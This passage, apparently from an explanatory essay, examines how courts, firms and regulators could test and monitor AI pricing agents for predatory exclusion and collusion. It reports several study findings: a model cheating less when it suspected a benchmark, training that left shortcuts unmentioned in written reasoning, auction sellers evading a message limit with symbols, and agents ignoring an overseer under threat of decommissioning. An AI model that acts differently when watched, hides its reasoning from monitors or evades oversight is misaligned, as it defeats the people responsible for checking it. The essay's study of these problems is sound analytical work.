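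A firm at risk of failing may also cut its prices to survive. If the expert's test made exit impossible for every firm, a struggling shop that had cut prices to keep its customers would look like a predator. It would be better to guarantee only the rival's survival and leave the agent's own firm at risk.

The expert should also repeat the training several times. A market can have several equilibria, as in Besanko and colleagues' model, so two agents could learn different prices by chance.

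Five runs with exit and five without would take less than two hours on one graphics card at the speed of the four-period experiment. A realistic simulation of an actual market would take far more work to build, and both sides in a court case would argue about its assumptions. The expert would also need the firm's training data and reward settings.

A shop that rents a language model from an AI developer cannot repeat the model's original training, and the developer is unlikely to do so for a small dispute about ink. The expert could instead change the simulated market, for example by giving the smaller shop a guaranteed loan and telling the agent about it. This would show whether the agent takes into account that the smaller shop might leave the market, but not how the agent came to do this.

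### Does software make strategy observable?

Sethi argues that experts should inspect or test pricing software because its strategy can be observed, whereas courts cannot observe what managers are thinking. If programmers wrote the rules, an expert can read them in the code, such as a rule that sets the price at 99.8 per cent of a rival's price. The expert needs to run a copy only if the software learned its own rules.

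Sethi's argument works well for a simple learning program. The ink shop's Q-table has a row for "rival short of cash". If €8 has the highest estimate in that row, the expert can read the strategy directly from the table.

An expert can learn much less by reading a language model. The instructions may be only "maximise profit", and the rest of the agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no expert can read like code. The expert can still test a copy, but small differences between the test and the real shop can change the result. When Tran and Yu added a reference price to the prompts of 19 trained models, 12 stuck to that price instead of the one they had learned. Those models were tiny. Stronger models may present a second problem, because they may detect that they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when its prompt described the task as part of a benchmark.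 An expert could reduce both problems by testing the copy with the shop's real instructions and recorded data.

Sethi's claim therefore holds in a weaker form for language models. Experts can estimate how often an agent attacks a weak rival, but they cannot find a rule proving that it always will.

Sethi's proposed remedies also suit collusion better than exclusion. One is to prevent the use of rivals' past prices in learning software, because a program must remember a price cut to punish it. But the predator in *Algorithmic Predation* drove out a rival even when it observed only which period it was in.

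### Messages and written reasoning

Foreclosure may not cause any unusual prices, but an agent that arranges it by email leaves a record. An automated search could look for messages in which an agent asks a supplier for exclusivity or makes a competitor's supplies depend on the competitor's prices. Such a search could have found the supply threat in Vending-Bench Arena.

Searching agents' output for talk of strategy would produce many false alarms. Tran and Yu found that open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 per cent of their responses but never retaliated. In a simulated trading market, about 80 per cent of one model's messages proposed acting together, yet the traders did nothing when one of them stopped cooperating.

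A reasoning trace can also be accurate without revealing anticompetitive conduct. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, had nine language models set prices over 300 rounds in markets with two or three sellers. They compared the models' written explanations of their prices with the factors that statistically predicted those prices. GPT-5's explanations were the most accurate in the three-seller market, but GPT-5 still kept its prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model correctly described its intention to cooperate but was wrong about what its prices were responding to.

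Lee and Park conclude that reading traces cannot be the only safeguard against collusion. Reading them could still be useful, since someone looking for signs of cooperation might well have caught the most collusive model. An agent that is excluding a rival might truthfully write that it is cutting its price to win contested customers and never mention that the shop those customers currently use is close to bankruptcy.

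Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not produce any released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. It also found that the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

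A firm that wants to monitor its agent through reasoning traces should avoid penalising the agent for what it writes in them. If training penalised every trace that mentioned ruining a competitor, the next version might still try to ruin competitors but not write about it.

### Trials of warnings and penalties

Monitoring might also deter an agent that takes it into account. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this with two copies of the language model DeepSeek-V3.1, which set prices against each other for 300 periods. The table's index is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 at the monopoly price. In these runs, the prompt prohibited the agents from doing anything that undermined profitability.

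| Condition | Average index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.569 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.242 | 6 of 7 |
| Hidden penalty for high prices | 0.080 | 3 of 7 |
| Additional seller with random prices | −0.367 | 0 of 7 |

The last row uses a different competitive benchmark because a third seller changes the market. With only one model and seven runs per condition, the exact figures are uncertain, but the hidden penalty seems to have worked better than the warning. Garra subtracted the penalty from the profits the agents saw, without telling them why. A search of their written plans found no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator, so someone reading the plans might not have learned why prices fell.

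A warning could also discourage an agent from cutting prices, which would protect its competitors at its customers' expense. With a second prompt, which encouraged undercutting, prices were below the competitive level without any intervention, and the index rose slightly with the warning, from −0.166 to −0.044. This could easily be chance, but a warning about predatory pricing seems more likely to discourage price cuts than one about collusion.

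The penalty applied only to high prices, so it would have no effect during a predatory price war, but it could still discourage one by reducing the profit afterwards. An additional seller could have a similar effect, because a predator gains little if a new competitor is certain to replace the old one. However, the seller in Garra's experiment could not go bankrupt, and its arrival pushed prices below the competitive benchmark. In a real market, prices that low could bankrupt a competitor already short of cash.

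Direct instructions may also help. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered their prices. But it adds that monitoring and verifying such instructions seems impractical now.

### An overseer that reads sellers' messages

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested an AI overseer. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal over 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The sellers could message each other. The overseer scored their messages for collusion from 1 to 4, and the sellers knew they could lose their licences. After any score of 4, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time.

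| Condition | Average trade price |
|---|---|
| Messages, no overseer | $90.52 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 |
| No messages | $87.71 |
| Messages and pressure from a chief executive | $96.26 |
| Messages, pressure and an overseer | $96.16 |

Oversight lowered the price by about $4, but the restriction on messages may explain much of this drop, since prices were almost as low when the sellers could not communicate at all. Some sellers tried to get around the restriction by sending single symbols, such as a downward arrow.

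The overseer made almost no difference once the chief executive had told the sellers to keep their margins healthy or be decommissioned. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the sellers prioritized meeting this demand over avoiding punishment.

An overseer of this kind would miss most forms of exclusion, because a price war requires no messages to rivals and a request for exclusivity goes to a supplier. The effect of pressure probably applies better to exclusion. The agents in Vending-Bench Arena also faced a shutdown if they earned too little, and they might have disregarded an overseer to the same extent. A firm that threatens its agent with shutdown should not rely on a warning about competition law to restrain it.

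### Who could demand a test

The European Commission's powers depend on which law it is enforcing. In an Article 102 case, Regulation 1/2003 lets it demand information and copy business records during an inspection. The Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest platforms, explicitly lets it demand access to data and algorithms, information about tests, and explanations of them. But the Commission may generally use what it collects under that act only to enforce it, so it cannot simply transfer a platform's code to an Article 102 case.

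In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority require a company to carry out a specified demonstration or test. This power covers only companies that the authority has designated as having strategic market status or is investigating for possible designation. The authority could require such a company to replay its pricing agent against a weak rival and a strong one, but it could not require a medium-sized ink shop to do the same.

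In the United States, the FTC and the Justice Department can demand documents, data and testimony before they sue. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, and in July 2024 it used this power to ask eight companies about tools that set prices for individual customers. Neither power clearly lets an agency order a company to run a new experiment. During the evidence-gathering stage of a lawsuit, federal court rules let each side ask to inspect, copy, test or sample the other's electronic records. The smaller ink shop could use these rules too, but its complaint would usually have to survive a motion to dismiss first. At that point it might have little evidence beyond the prices, because it would not yet have seen the software.

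### Who could monitor every day

The firm that runs the agent is in the best position to monitor it. The firm knows its own costs, has the agent's instructions and messages, and can run tests whenever it likes. But it profits if the agent excludes a rival, so it has little reason to look carefully unless it fears a penalty.

A marketplace operator could monitor all its sellers at once. It can see when a small seller runs low on stock, which large seller then cuts its price, and which sellers file complaints against which others. It may also notice the same pattern across hundreds of products, which no single seller could. However, an operator that sells its own goods, as Amazon does, may itself be excluding rivals, so a competition authority would need some way to check its reports.

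A competition authority has the clearest reason to look for exclusion but usually gets the data last. It can't read every firm's messages, so it would probably use complaints and market screens to choose a few agents to test. The vendor of a pricing agent could help, since it may see its software harming the competitors of several clients in similar ways, but it also wants to keep those clients.

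All these tests work only if someone has kept the evidence. By the time the smaller ink shop has closed and complained, the larger shop may have retrained its agent, or the developer may have withdrawn the language model behind it. A dominant firm could easily store a Q-table and a list of past prices each month. If the firm rents a language model, it could keep the instructions, the data and the messages, but only the developer could keep the old model available for testing.
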